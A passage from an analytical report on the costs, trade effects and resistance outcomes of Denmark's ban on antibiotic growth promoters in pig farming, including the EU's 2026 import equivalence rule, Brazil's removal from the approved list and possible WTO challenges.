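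Critics of the ban focus on the years just after it. *Benefits and risks of antimicrobial use in food-producing animals*, a review by Hao and colleagues, states that weaner mortality rose from 2.7% to 3.5% and gut infections after weaning rose by 600%. Schlundt and Aarestrup (2017) replied in a commentary that they could not find the 600% figure in the sources the review cited. They also objected that the mortality figures covered only the years immediately before and after the ban.

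They have a good case on the infections. In the study of 150 farms, treatments for diarrhoea rose by about 150%, and farmers may have treated some pigs that were not ill. Their objection on mortality is weaker, because an initial loss should appear in the first years, and WHO's own figures show an increase nearly as large. A long comparison is useful for finding out whether the loss lasted.

*The Banning of Anti-Microbial Growth Promoters and Farm Efficiency Effects* (Lawson, Sauer and colleagues, 2007) measured total factor productivity, which is a farm's output relative to everything it uses, including feed, labour and animals. Unlike growth or deaths, this measure reflects farmers' adjustments as well as the direct effect on the pigs. The study found that none of the ban's steps in 1995, 1998 and 1999 had a statistically significant effect on productivity. Farmers had cut costs and shifted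 towards selling breeding pigs, for which German buyers paid well.

But the study covered only 11 farms over 13 years, out of about 4,300 that produced both weaners and finishers. With so few farms, it could easily miss a loss of 1%. The 11 farms were larger than average, and all had stayed in business for the full 13 years, so the sample excluded any farm that the ban forced to close. The study still helps rule out a large loss on established farms.

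### What American economists expected

Dermot Hayes and Helen Jensen, agricultural economists at Iowa State University, used Denmark's experience to forecast the effect of a similar ban in the United States. In *Choices*, they estimated the cost at $4.50 per pig in the first year, or about 4.5% of production costs. The Danish estimate was worth roughly a dollar at the time, and most of the difference comes from items that Udesen did not include.

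| Cost in the US forecast | Dollars per pig | Treatment in the Danish estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Losses at the weaning stage | 1.25 | Included |
| Veterinary care, minus savings on growth promoters | 0.25 | Included |
| Losses at the finishing stage | 1.05 | Left out; WHO found no clear effect |
| Vaccine against a gut infection | 0.75 | Left out; not on sale in Europe |
| Lower prices for pigs of uneven weight | 0.65 | Left out |
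| Extra buildings | 0.55 | Left out; nobody measured them |

The first two items add up to $1.50, which is fairly close to the Danish figure. Some of the other costs would be specific to the United States, and others may have existed in Denmark without appearing in Udesen's estimate. American slaughterhouses pay less for pigs outside a standard weight range, and pigs vary more in weight without growth promoters. Danish farmers persuaded their slaughterhouses to accept more light pigs, but because the farmers owned the slaughterhouses, they may still have paid for the variation.

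Hayes and Jensen also cite an estimate of $4 per pig for Denmark itself, from a Danish pig vet who spoke at an American conference in 2003. They don't break it down, so it is hard to compare with Udesen's figure. But the two estimates, both from people who worked with Danish pigs, differ by a factor of about four.

In the forecast, the finishing stage accounts for $1.05 of the $4.50 cost, or 23%, which fits their rule of thumb that the finisher ban brought 80% of the benefit for 20% of the cost. The Danish production records suggest that even this share is too high, since they show no measurable loss in finishers.

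An earlier forecast was higher still. *Economic Impact of a Ban on the Use of Over-the-Counter Antibiotics*, by Hayes, Jensen and colleagues, relied mainly on Sweden's experience and predicted an initial cost of $6.05 per pig. About $1.20 of that was for troughs and space to restrict piglets' feed, an expense the economists acknowledged might prove unnecessary. The National Pork Producers Council, an American industry group, paid for part of the study. The effects of Sweden's ban are also hard to separate from those of a strict animal welfare law it passed two years later.

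Even so, that study projected that farmers' profits would fall by only $0.79 per pig after ten years. Higher costs would reduce the supply of pork and raise its price, so American shoppers would pay for most of the ban. Farmers can pass on costs this way when everyone supplying the market faces the same rule. Danish farmers sold about 85% of their pork abroad, much of it in competition with producers under different rules, so they had far less power to raise prices. The same increase in costs could therefore hurt a Danish farmer more than an American one.

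### Costs that the averages leave out

The biggest gap in the Danish figures is the cost of buildings. WHO warned repeatedly that its estimate left out changes to production systems, which might have been expensive for some farmers. The Danish Bacon and Meat Council told the panel that farmers had made these changes for other reasons. That is plausible, since the industry was also adapting to *Salmonella* controls and new welfare rules. But the council had agreed to the phase-out on its members' behalf, which gave it a reason to play down the cost.

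Later building prices give a rough idea of how large this cost could be. *How Valuable are Antimicrobials for Pig Production?* (Jensen, Belay and Olsen, 2021) puts the cost of building a place for one weaner at €240 in 2017–18 and assumes that building costs rose by 2% a year. That implies about €170 in 2000. If a building lasts 20 years and the farmer pays 5% interest, each place costs almost €14 a year. Keeping a pig there for another 2.7 days then costs about 10 cents, or less than 1 krone, which would hardly change the Danish estimate.

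A new weaner barn costs more than €2 per pig if six pigs a year pass through each place in it. That is at least double WHO's figure for all the other losses together. On most farms, only part of this cost would be due to the ban, because old barns need replacing eventually. But a farmer who had to rebuild years early could have lost several times the average loss.

The effects varied widely between farms. FAO cites a study in which 11% of finisher farms reported harm that the ban might have caused, even though the national figures showed almost none. One of the 11 farms that Lawson and colleagues studied became less efficient after the first ban, while most of the others improved or held steady. Hayes and Jensen expected the worst losses on farms that mixed pigs of different ages, which still raised up to a fifth of American pigs. They thought some of these farms' owners would give up rather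 than pay for new systems. Jensen later concluded in *Reducing Antibiotic Use in Animal Production Systems* that the best-managed farms could stay as productive without the drugs, though at some extra cost.

Farm closures also make the averages look better, because a farm that closes drops out of the records. The number of pig farmers in Denmark fell from about 27,000 in 1993 to 10,000 in 2004, while production grew. The number had been falling for decades, and WHO saw no obvious change in the trend when the drugs were withdrawn. The ban could still have contributed to some closures, but no study has distinguished those from the rest.

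These gaps have persisted. In 2019 FAO still put the cost at about €1 per pig, citing WHO. *Exploring antibiotic stewardship interventions within a One Health context*, a more recent review, gives the same figure, but warns that the effect of cutting antibiotics is hard to isolate because farmers usually pay for other preventive measures at the same time. Patience and Ramirez call the cost to pork producers "controversial" and note that few properly controlled studies exist. The Danish figure of about 1% is the best available estimate, but it is closer to a minimum than a midpoint, since most of the known omissions would raise it. The production records make a loss of 10% very unlikely.

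Danish farmers also kept the right to treat sick animals, which limited what the ban could cost them. Jensen, Belay and Olsen estimated the value of the antibiotics farmers still used between 2008 and 2016. On an average farm, being able to treat a 15 kg weaner for one more day was worth roughly 26 to 60 cents in the short run. The value was lower once farmers had time to adjust, and it differed considerably between farms. A few days of treatment could be worth more to a farmer than the estimated loss from giving up growth promoters.

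## What happened to exports and market share

Around 2002 Denmark was the world's largest pork exporter, according to WHO. About 85% of its pork went abroad, mainly to Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan. Pork made up almost half of the country's agricultural exports and 6% of its total exports. Foreign buyers chose mainly on price and quality, so even a 1% rise in production costs could have reduced Denmark's sales.

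### What the economic model predicted

The economists Jacobsen and Jensen used a model to project that Danish pig production would be 1.4% lower by 2010 than without the ban, and that pork exports would be 1.7% lower. They projected that poultry exports would be 0.5% higher, because chicken farmers compete with pig farmers for inputs and customers.

The lost pig production is a level effect, a one-time loss after which growth continues at the old rate. A growth effect lowers the rate, so the loss gets larger every year. If the ban had lowered production by a further 1.4% every year, production would have grown by only about 6% in fifteen years, instead of the 28.7% that the model projected.

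Production responds more strongly to costs in the Danish model than in the American forecast by Hayes and colleagues. They expected a 4.5% rise in costs to reduce American pig production by 3.2% after ten years, or about 0.7% for each 1% rise. In the Danish model, production falls by about 1.3% for each 1% rise. A stronger response makes sense for Denmark, because its farmers depended heavily on exports.

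If the model is right, the ban was survivable, since output and exports stayed within a few percent of what they would have been. But the result depends on Udesen's estimate of the cost. When the economists raised that estimate by a quarter, the production loss rose roughly in proportion, from 1.4% to 1.7%. If export losses also rise in proportion, the $4 per pig that Choices cites for Denmark would reduce exports by nearly 7%, which is harder to call survivable. Nobody ran the model with a cost that high, so this is only a rough guide.

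### More pigs, but fewer slaughtered in Denmark

Danish farmers now produce far more pigs than they did before the ban. They produced 31.8 million in 2025, according to the Danish Agriculture & Food Council's *Statistics 2025 Pigmeat* (2026), an industry publication. But Danish slaughterhouses slaughtered 15.0 million pigs in 2025, down from 20.9 million in 2011. Farmers exported another 16.7 million as weaners, mostly to Poland and Germany.

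The details suggest that this shift abroad had a cause other than leakage from the ban. The live pigs that Denmark exported in 2025 weighed about 31 kg on average, so most of them had already passed through the weaner stage, when the ban was expensive, on Danish farms. A farmer trying to escape the ban would have moved weaners abroad and kept finishers at home, because raising finishers without the drugs cost almost nothing extra. Danish farmers did the reverse. They also sent the pigs to countries under the same EU ban, and slaughterings did not start to fall until more than a decade after Danish farmers gave up growth promoters.

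Wages are a more likely explanation, at least for the pigs that went to Poland. In 2024 an hour of manufacturing labour cost 397 kroner in Denmark and 116 kroner in Poland, according to the Danish Agriculture & Food Council. In Germany it cost 360 kroner, only 9% less than in Denmark, so wages explain much less of the trade with Germany.

The number of Danish farms with pigs fell from 29,903 in 1990 to 1,706 in 2025. It fell by 56% in the 1990s, when most farmers used growth promoters for most of the decade, and by 62% in the 2000s. The decline was slightly faster after the ban, so the ban may have had some effect on small farms. But the decline slowed in the 2010s and was fastest after 2020, which a ban that took effect two decades earlier is unlikely to explain.

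### Protection inside the EU

About two-thirds of Denmark's exports by weight went to other EU countries in 2025. These sales are weak evidence of the cost of acting alone, because farmers in those countries were also under EU bans. Danish farmers competed with few unrestricted producers in the EU market, because few outside suppliers could sell pork there.

Tariffs are one reason. The EU charges €53.60 per 100 kg on imported pig carcasses and between €46.70 and €86.90 on fresh and frozen cuts, according to *EU and UK import tariff rates for selected pig meat products*, published by AHDB, a British farming body. The tariff on an 80 kg carcass is about €43, more than forty times WHO's estimate of what the ban cost per pig. A foreign farmer who saved a euro per pig by using growth promoters would still have been far from undercutting a European one.

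Some pork can enter the EU at a lower tariff under quotas. Most of these quotas are first come, first served, and the full tariff applies once importers have filled them (Wilkins, *EU pig meat TRQs*, 2019). But in 2018–19, importers requested only 765 of the 35,265 tonnes available under the main quota, or about 2% (European Commission, *Import quota Pigmeat sector*, 2019). This suggests the full tariff was not the only obstacle. European pork may have been cheap enough to compete even with imports at the lower tariff, or foreign suppliers may have struggled to meet other EU requirements.

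The EU imported only 98,000 tonnes of pork in 2025 and consumed 19.1 million tonnes. European farmers kept their home market, but they had never faced many competitors there who were free of similar restrictions. A jurisdiction that could not shield its own market might have fared differently.

### Sales to Japan, China and other outside markets

Sales outside the EU are a better test, because no EU tariff protects a Danish exporter in Tokyo or Shanghai. But until April 2012 the EU paid exporters refunds of about 1 to 2 kroner per kilogram on some processed pork, such as sausages and luncheon meat. Where a refund was available, it was worth at least ten times the cost of the ban, which was roughly 0.10 krone per kilogram of carcass.

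European pork exporters as a group gained market share outside the EU. *The impact of animal welfare regulations on pork trade* (Ferguson, Wallenbeck and colleagues, 2025) gives trade figures for 13 European countries, including Denmark and the other large producers. These countries' share of the pork imported by countries outside the EU rose from about 29% by value in 1991 to about 43% in 2020, a period in which the EU banned every antibiotic growth promoter.

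However, 2020 was an unusually good year. African swine fever had caused a shortage of pork in China, and EU exports of pork and by-products reached a record 6.23 million tonnes. By 2025 they had fallen to 4.3 million, according to S&P Global's *EU pork exporters brace for tougher 2026 as China tariffs bite* (2026), and the European share had probably fallen too. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the ban made European pork uncompetitive.

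The destinations of Denmark's exports changed more than their volume. The Danish Agriculture & Food Council gives the following totals, which include live pigs and by-products.

| Market | 2005 (thousand tonnes) | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU countries, without the UK | 943 | 1,185 | 1,240 |
| United Kingdom | 303 | 220 | 139 |
| Japan | 230 | 122 | 43 |
| China and Hong Kong | 44 | 244 | 200 |
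| Other countries | 273 | 200 | 262 |
| Total | 1,792 | 1,972 | 1,884 |

Sales outside the EU, excluding the United Kingdom, fell by about 8% between 2005 and 2025. The series begins five years after Danish farmers stopped using the last growth promoters, so it cannot show an immediate loss, but Japan was still buying 230,000 tonnes a year in 2005.

The later collapse in Danish pork sales to Japan is the best evidence for the view that the ban hurt Denmark. American farmers could still use growth promoters, and US pork exports to Japan rose from $554 million in 1998 to $1,447 million in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Potential Trade Implications of Restrictions on Antimicrobial Use in Animal Production*. Total US pork exports roughly quadrupled over the same period.

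But Spain supplied Japan with 169,000 tonnes of fresh and frozen pork in 2025, far more than Denmark and behind only Canada and the United States. Spanish farmers had been under the full EU ban since 2006, so the ban cannot by itself explain why Denmark lost so much of the Japanese market. Spain's labour costs, at 203 kroner an hour, were much lower than Denmark's. Spain has also overtaken Denmark as the EU's largest exporter of pork to countries outside the EU, so Denmark lost its lead to a country with the same restriction.

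Disease can change trade far more than the ban was likely to. Germany exported over a million tonnes of pork a year outside the EU before 2020, but only 335,000 in 2025, largely because importers restricted German pork over African swine fever. In November 2025 Japan suspended imports from Spain for the same reason. Exports also vary widely in ordinary years. Denmark's total exports rose by 5% between 2024 and 2025, and its meat and by-product sales to the Philippines rose by 41%, according to Euromeat News' *Denmark increased its pork exports in 2025*. Nobody could detect a 1.7% loss among changes this large. The trade record makes it very unlikely that the ban caused a collapse, but it can't confirm the model's estimate.

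### Whether Danish pork earned a higher price

A higher price could have compensated farmers for the ban, but Jacobsen and Jensen left this possibility out of their model. The WHO panel expected the ban to increase confidence in Danish pork and help farmers keep valuable customers, but wrote that evidence of this was "difficult to find". It attributed the recovery in pig prices after 1999 mainly to their normal cycle.

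Hayes and colleagues also wanted to know whether Danish producers had gained a marketing advantage, but they reported no premium.

One reason may be that few importing countries asked for pork produced without growth promoters. In 2011 the Congressional Research Service could not confirm that any of the five largest markets for American pork restricted the drugs, and it concluded that antibiotic use had not been a significant factor in American meat trade. Some companies did want limits. *Choices* reports that McDonald's announced in 2003 that its direct suppliers would have to stop using medically important antibiotics for growth. Such demands may have helped Denmark keep customers without raising the price they paid, and the available evidence suggests that Danish farmers had to absorb the cost.

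### When stricter rules did reduce exports

Pig welfare rules offer a less reassuring comparison. Ferguson and colleagues studied pork trade among their 13 countries from 1991 to 2020. They looked at six welfare issues, including how farmers house pregnant sows, how early they wean piglets and how much space pigs get in the final stage of fattening. They gave each country one point for every issue on which its rules went well beyond the EU minimum. Austria, Finland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom became stricter relative to that minimum during the period, but Denmark did not.

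The researchers first compared trade between each pair of countries over time, controlling for national income, EU membership, animal disease and environmental policy. Each extra point was associated with a 24% fall in pork exports to the other countries in the study. The result was almost the same when they used trade in beef or chicken as a comparison, which helps to rule out changes that affected all meat as the cause.

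The study then followed exports before and after a country tightened its rules. Exports were up to 49% lower four years afterwards. The effect was strongest three to six years after the change and then faded, possibly because the industry needed time to adapt.

Neither method rules out the possibility that weak exports led to strict rules. Farmers who sell mainly at home may accept demanding standards more readily, and Sweden and Finland had never exported much pork. The researchers therefore predicted how strict each country would become based on how many people belonged to animal rights groups in a 1990 survey. They assumed that membership affected pork exports only through the rules. With this method, each extra point reduced exports by 78% over 29 years, or about 5% a year.

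That last number is uncertain because membership in the survey only roughly predicts which countries had extra rules. Belgium had the second-highest membership but no extra rules, while the United Kingdom had low membership and strict rules. All three methods also depend on changes in only five countries, and the study has no data on how much the rules cost farmers.

Ferguson and colleagues also found no effect on exports to countries outside the study. If stricter rules had made pork much more expensive to produce, exporters should have lost sales in Asia as well. Buyers may switch suppliers more easily among neighbouring countries that trade without tariffs. Or something else may have reduced trade among these countries, in which case the estimates are too high. Imports did not clearly rise, so farmers seem to have kept their domestic customers. The average price of exported pork did not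 detectably change, which suggests that foreign buyers paid no premium for better animal welfare.

Even if the true effect is much smaller than 24%, this is evidence that a country that acts alone can lose a substantial share of its exports. There are two plausible reasons why Denmark's antibiotic ban had a milder effect. First, farmers can stop buying a feed additive without rebuilding, whereas group housing and extra space often require new barns or fewer pigs in the old ones. Second, most of Denmark's European competitors soon faced nearly the same antibiotic rules, while some of the differences in welfare rules lasted for decades.

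Production also moved after California banned battery cages for hens. Egg production in the state fell, and imports from other states made up for the loss, according to a study by Mullally and Lusk that Ferguson and colleagues cite. A later study found that a few firms came to supply more of those imports. But when Ferguson examined cage bans in EU countries, he found no significant effect on egg imports, so similar rules don't always lead to leakage.

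### Why successful bans may be misleading

Denmark has no close comparison country that kept using growth promoters. Its European competitors soon faced similar bans, and countries outside Europe differed in wages, feed prices and disease as well as in their antibiotic rules. Sweden banned the drugs first, but it is also a poor test of how a ban affects trade because the government tightly controlled its pork market at the time.

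The evidence also has a selection problem, because governments are more likely to adopt a ban, and to keep it, where farmers can cope without the drugs. Sweden's farmers asked for their ban, and Denmark's agreed to most of theirs. Both countries had modern farms. Laxminarayan and colleagues expect a ban to cost little in rich countries with good hygiene and more in countries with less developed farms, which are the least represented in the evidence. They estimate that a worldwide ban would reduce meat production by 1.3% if animals respond to the drugs as they did in trials from the 2000s, and by 3% if they respond as they did in the 1980s.

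Failed restrictions are easier to overlook. British poultry producers gave up growth promoters in 2000 under agreements with retailers. By 2003, according to Choices, disease had become such a problem in their flocks that they were bringing back antibiotics to prevent it.

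## The EU rule that imported meat must meet the same standard

When the EU banned the last growth promoters in 2006, the ban applied only to European farmers. Producers in Brazil or the United States could keep using the drugs and still sell to Europeans, provided they paid the tariff and their meat met the EU's limits on drug residues and its other health rules. Tariffs, however, kept most foreign pork out.

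On 3 September 2026, the EU began holding foreign meat producers to the antibiotic restriction that its own farmers had followed for twenty years. An import equivalence rule like this one, known in EU debates as a mirror measure, requires foreign producers to follow the same restriction as domestic ones if they want to sell in that market. Any jurisdiction that restricts its own producers, whether of meat or of AI models, has a reason to want such a rule.

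### Why it took more than seven years

The rule comes from Article 118 of Regulation 2019/6, the EU's December 2018 law on veterinary medicines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1189* (European Commission, 2026) restates its requirements. Farmers abroad may not give animals destined for the EU any antimicrobial to promote growth or increase yield. They also may not use drugs that the EU reserves for certain infections in people, even to treat a sick animal.

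At first nobody could enforce the rule, because the EU had not yet said which drugs it reserved for people or what proof it would accept. The Commission specified both over the following years.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2018 | Regulation 2019/6 sets out the principle in Article 118 |
| July 2022 | The Commission lists the antimicrobials reserved for people |
| February 2023 | Delegated Regulation 2023/905 sets the conditions for imports |
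| January 2024 | The Commission issues new model certificates for exports to the EU |
| October 2024 | The Commission publishes the first list of approved countries |
| June 2026 | The Commission revises the list and removes Brazil |
| 3 September 2026 | The conditions begin to apply |

More than four years passed between the law and the import conditions, partly because Regulation 2019/6 as a whole did not apply until January 2022. The last two years were a deliberate transition. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2598* (2024) explains that the conditions apply 24 months after the new certificates came into use. Beef cattle often live for two years or more, so a much earlier date would have shut out animals that farmers had treated before they knew what the certificate would require.

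### How the EU checks what foreign farmers fed their animals

A laboratory often cannot tell from a piece of meat whether the animal ate growth promoters. The doses are low, the gut barely absorbs some of the drugs, and a farmer can stop using them well before slaughter. Even a positive test may not show that a drug was used to promote growth, because farmers can legally treat disease with many of the same drugs. Denmark's ban also depended on why a farmer used a drug, but the Danish authorities could check sales and prescription records, which the EU does not have for farms in Brazil.

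The EU relies on the exporting country's government to show that meat meets the standard. Meat may enter only from a country on the Commission's list. To get on the list, a government must send the Commission evidence that its exporters comply, including how it traces animals and meat back to their origin. Each consignment also needs an official certificate. The guarantee covers the animal's whole life, so a farmer cannot give the drugs to young animals and stop before selling them.

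The Commission approves countries product by product. The 2024 list had 72 countries and territories. The 2026 list has 92, but many of those qualify only for honey or farmed fish, and twelve may send pork from their own pigs. Some countries have a separate mark that lets them process meat for the EU if the meat comes from the EU or another approved country. Without that condition, an exporter in an unapproved country could send meat through an approved one. Singapore has this status for beef, pork and poultry.

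The rule still has gaps. It does not apply to composite products, which combine processed animal ingredients with plant ones, as many ready meals do. More importantly, the guarantees cover only animals and products intended for the EU, so a country can keep a separate supply chain for Europe and let its farmers use growth promoters for every other market. This makes the rule easier for exporters to accept, but a country can comply fully even if most of its farms change nothing.

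### Brazil's exclusion

In 2024 Brazil was on the list for six product groups, including beef, poultry and honey. In May 2026 the Commission announced that it would remove all six, and the June regulation did so. Brazil was the only country to drop off the list entirely, while 21 others were added. The Commission said it removed Brazil because it had received no information guaranteeing that the country would comply by September. The rule puts the burden of proof on the exporting country, so the Commission did not need to show that any particular shipment contained a banned drug. EconoTimes' *EU Postpones Vote on Brazilian Poultry and Honey Export Access* (2026) points out that the removal was not based on such a finding.

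The affected Brazilian exports were worth about $1.8 billion a year, according to Santos (2026) in *EU Formally Bans Brazilian Meat From September Over Antimicrobial Rules*. Brazil shipped about $1 billion of beef to the EU in 2025, according to government figures in ABC News' *European Union halts imports of Brazilian goods including beef* (2026). EconoTimes puts the EU's imports of Brazilian poultry meat in 2024 at €625 million. European buyers also had something to lose, since Brazil supplied 32% of the EU's poultry imports by volume that year.

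Three days before the suspension began, a Commission spokeswoman said exports could resume once Brazil demonstrated compliance, but gave no timetable (The Brussels Times, *EU decides to suspend imports of Brazilian meat from Thursday*, 2026). Brazilian exporters protested. Their beef association said it would keep selling to its other markets, but that nothing could automatically replace Europe because different countries buy different cuts (ABC News). The national farmers' confederation told the foreign ministry in a letter that the EU had ignored how rigorous Brazil's inspection system was.

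By then Commission auditors were already in Brazil, looking at poultry and honey. They concluded that the country's procedures, inspector training and official controls could provide the guarantees that EU law requires, as Euractiv's *Un audit mené à Bruxelles ouvre la voie à la reprise* reports. They found a weakness in how Brazil supervised the makers of premixes, the concentrated additives for poultry feed, but Brazil corrected it during the visit. The correction tightened oversight of feed companies but did not change which drugs Brazilian farmers may use for other markets.

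The auditors did not examine beef. When the suspension took effect, Brazil had not yet given the assurances the Commission wanted before a beef audit, according to Euronews' *EU suspension of Brazilian meat comes into force, despite negociations* (2026). Beef is also harder to certify than chicken. A broiler lives about six weeks, usually on one farm, but a steer may pass through several farms over some years. Someone has to vouch for what it ate on each.

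On 21 October the Commission said it would propose putting Brazil back on the list for chicken and honey, but not beef (Folha de S.Paulo's *Comissão Europeia sinaliza retomada das importações de frango e mel do Brasil* (2026)). The member states must vote on such a change, and they postponed the vote planned for 17 November. A Commission spokesperson said some governments wanted to know more about Brazil's controls.

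At the start of December, Augusto Luís Billi, the Brazilian agriculture ministry's trade secretary, said that Brazil had met every technical requirement and asked for a "strictly technical" decision, free of commercial and political concerns (Jornal Económico, *Brasil espera decisão técnica da UE para retomar exportações de carne*, 2026). Oswald's *Brasil aposta em apoio da Itália para retomar exportações de frango* (2026) reports that Brazil was also counting on support from Italy, which would help because these votes take account of population. As of 5 December, Brazil remained off the list for all six product groups, and the committee was due to meet on 8 and 9 December.

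### A level playing field or protectionism

Supporters of the rule can argue that it is unfair to forbid European farmers a drug and then let them lose sales to foreign farmers who use it. They can also argue that resistant bacteria can arrive on imported meat, so a ban that covers only domestic farms leaves consumers partly exposed.

Critics see the rule as a trade barrier. In January 2026 the EU signed a free trade agreement with Mercosur, the bloc formed by Brazil, Argentina, Paraguay and Uruguay, over strong opposition from European farmers. The agreement began to apply provisionally on 1 May, and the Commission announced Brazil's removal the same month. Robson Goncalves, an economist at the Fundação Getulio Vargas in Brazil, told the Associated Press that the removal was "a political measure" to protect European agribusiness while the agreement was not yet fully in force. He expected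 more measures of this kind.

The agreement gives European farmers a stronger motive to support other barriers to imports, because tariffs will protect them less. After a five-year phase-in, Mercosur countries will be able to sell up to 180,000 tonnes of poultry a year in the EU duty-free. That is more than 60% of what Brazil alone sold there in 2024.

But the timing is weaker evidence of protectionism than it looks. The Commission had set the September 2026 date by October 2024, more than a year before the EU signed the agreement, and the principle goes back to 2018. Protectionism also doesn't explain well why the EU suspended Brazil but let Argentina, Paraguay and Uruguay, all competitive beef exporters, keep their approval for beef. *EU Suspends Brazilian Meat as Mercosur Quota Fight Drags On* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that, as the suspension took effect, ministers again failed to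 settle how the four countries would divide the beef quota the agreement gives them.

The delay in November is harder to defend on health grounds, because the Commission's auditors had found the poultry and honey controls adequate and made no recommendations. The chair of the Irish Farmers' Association's poultry committee nonetheless said that governments were right to ask for more details. Euronews' *EU countries delay vote on Brazilian chicken ban* (2026) connects the dispute to divisions over Mercosur, and Observador's *Brasil espera decisão técnica da UE para retomar exportações de carne* (2026) notes that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had also criticised Brazilian meat. Some governments may have had real questions about traceability, but protectionism becomes a more plausible explanation the longer Brazilian chicken stays out after a favourable audit.

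The Danish cost figures suggest another way to tell the two motives apart, which is to watch whether a country that complies actually gets back on the list. Giving up growth promoters cost Danish broiler farmers very little. If Brazilian farms are similar, the drugs give them almost no price advantage in chicken, and removing it would barely affect trade. European poultry farmers would then gain little from the "level playing field" that compliance creates, and much more if Brazil stays off the list.

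### The hormone dispute and the legal risk

The Brazilian farmers' confederation complained of the "nullification and impairment" of benefits that Brazil could legitimately expect. The phrase comes from trade treaties. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a country can sometimes claim compensation for a measure that upsets its reasonable expectations, even if the measure breaks no rule. The argument looks weak here because the EU published Article 118 seven years before it signed the Mercosur agreement. Brazil could hardly have expected to sell meat under the old conditions indefinitely.

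A more serious challenge would concern the science. The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health lets countries set their own level of protection, but they must base their measures on a risk assessment. The EU lost a case on this point in 1998. It had banned growth hormones for cattle in the 1980s and, from 1989, refused beef from treated animals. The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO, whose Appellate Body found that the EU had general studies showing the hormones could cause cancer but had not properly assessed the risk from residues in the meat of cattle treated to promote growth.

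The EU's hormone ban also applied to European farmers, but the EU still lost the WTO case because it lacked the required risk assessment. Applying a rule equally answers the charge that it favours domestic producers, but it does not remove the need for a risk assessment. The Appellate Body overturned an earlier finding that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade.

The EU has better evidence on antibiotics than it had on hormones, at least for some drugs. Avoparcin and virginiamycin are closely related to drugs used in human medicine, and researchers have traced resistant bacteria from farms to people. International guidance also supports the EU this time. The Codex Alimentarius, the body whose food standards the WTO uses as a reference, had approved limits for most of the disputed hormones, but its 2021 guidance on antibiotic resistance advises against using medically important antimicrobials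 to promote growth. The weakness in the EU's case is that Article 118 covers every antimicrobial used to promote growth, including those that doctors never use. The EU would need to show that those drugs pose a risk too, and the hormone ruling suggests that general evidence about antibiotics might not be enough.

Delay could also expose the EU to a WTO complaint. WTO members must complete their checks and approvals without undue delay, and in 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had broken this obligation by holding up approvals of genetically modified crops. If governments keep postponing the vote on Brazilian chicken, Brazil could make a similar argument without disputing the antibiotic rule. The WTO's Appellate Body has not functioned since 2019 because it has no judges, but Brazil and the EU have both joined a substitute appeals system, so the EU could not escape a ruling by appealing to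 the inactive body.

Losing a WTO case would not necessarily force the EU to drop the rule. The EU kept its hormone ban after the ruling against it, and in 1999 the WTO authorised the United States to retaliate against $116.8 million of European trade a year. Under a 2009 settlement, the EU let in a quota of beef from untreated cattle duty-free. The EU's economy was large enough to absorb the penalty. A small country would find it harder to hold out, because it has fewer buyers to offer and less room to absorb retaliation.

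### Sales outside the EU

The import rule protects European farmers only when they sell in Europe. A Danish exporter selling to Japan still competes with American and Canadian pork, and the EU can't control how those pigs are raised. The EU pork industry faces most of its foreign competition in export markets, since in 2025 the EU exported roughly forty times as much pork as it imported, counting by-products in the exports.

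The rule may even make competition abroad slightly harder for European companies. Brazilian exporters who lose their European customers will look for others, and some of their meat will end up in markets where European companies also sell.

Danish pig farmers gain very little from the rule even inside the EU, where they already faced few outside suppliers.

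## Whether antibiotic use and resistance fell

The bans were meant to protect people from resistant bacteria, so if resistance stayed the same, they did not succeed, even if costs were low and exports held steady. Resistance can fall in animals without measurably changing in people, so we need separate evidence for animals and for people.

### How much farms used

Danish pig farms used 100 mg of antibiotics per kilogram of pig produced in 1992, 31 mg in 1999 and 49 mg in 2008, according to *Changes in the use of antimicrobials and the effects on productivity*. Use halved over the sixteen years, but it was lowest in 1999, when farmers were giving up the last growth promoters, and then rose by more than half.

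All of that later rise was in therapeutic use, because farmers had stopped buying growth promoters. WHO gives separate figures for therapeutic use and growth promotion in Danish food animals.

| Year | Growth promoters (tonnes) | Therapeutic use (tonnes) | Total (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 115.8 | 89.9 | 205.7 |
| 1996 | 105.5 | 48.0 | 153.5 |
| 1998 | 49.3 | 57.3 | 106.6 |
| 1999 | 12.3 | 61.9 | 74.2 |
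| 2000 | 0 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| 2001 | 0 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| 2002 | 0 | 94.3 | 94.3 |

Between 1996 and 2001, farmers gave up about 106 tonnes of growth promoters and used about 46 tonnes more antibiotics for treatment. The extra treatment replaced a little over two-fifths of the growth promoters by weight.

How much therapeutic use rose depends on the starting year. It nearly doubled between 1996 and 2001, but it had been almost as high in 1994 as in 2001, before the government limited vets' profits on the drugs. WHO therefore concluded that therapeutic use had only returned to its earlier peak. The 1994 figure may be incomplete, in which case the true peak was higher than recorded.

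Whatever the starting year, at least part of the rise looks like a direct response to the loss of growth promoters. Researchers followed about 120 Danish farms from 1998 to 2000. Weaners received about 0.8 daily doses per pig per month before the farms removed growth promoters from weaner feed and about 1.5 afterwards, and use was still at that level a year later. Among finishers, use rose from 0.2 to 0.4 doses but returned to the old level within twelve months.

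Tetracyclines and macrolides accounted for most of the increase. Tetracycline use rose from 12,100 kg in 1998 to 27,900 kg in 2001, according to Choices, though WHO's slightly later table has 28,300 kg for 2001. WHO's figure for macrolides and some related drugs rose from 7,100 kg to 19,900 kg. Use of fluoroquinolones, which are more important in human medicine, fell sharply. One company had withdrawn its fluoroquinolone premix for pig feed because of concerns about resistance, and the Danish authorities had advised vets to prescribe the drugs sparingly.

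Totals by weight greatly understate the fall in exposure. WHO estimated that Danish pigs ate about 350 million daily doses of tylosin as a growth promoter in 1996 and about 50 million as treatment in 2000. The real fall was larger, because WHO counted both at the treatment dose. A growth-promoting dose was only about half as large, so the same weight of drug lasted about twice as many days.

Before the ban, most Danish pigs and broilers ate antibiotics nearly every day. By 2001, the average pig received them for about 8 days of its roughly 170-day life, and the average broiler for less than half a day of its 42-day life. On a typical day, vets were treating about 11% of weaners and 2% of finishers.

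### Why use is rising again

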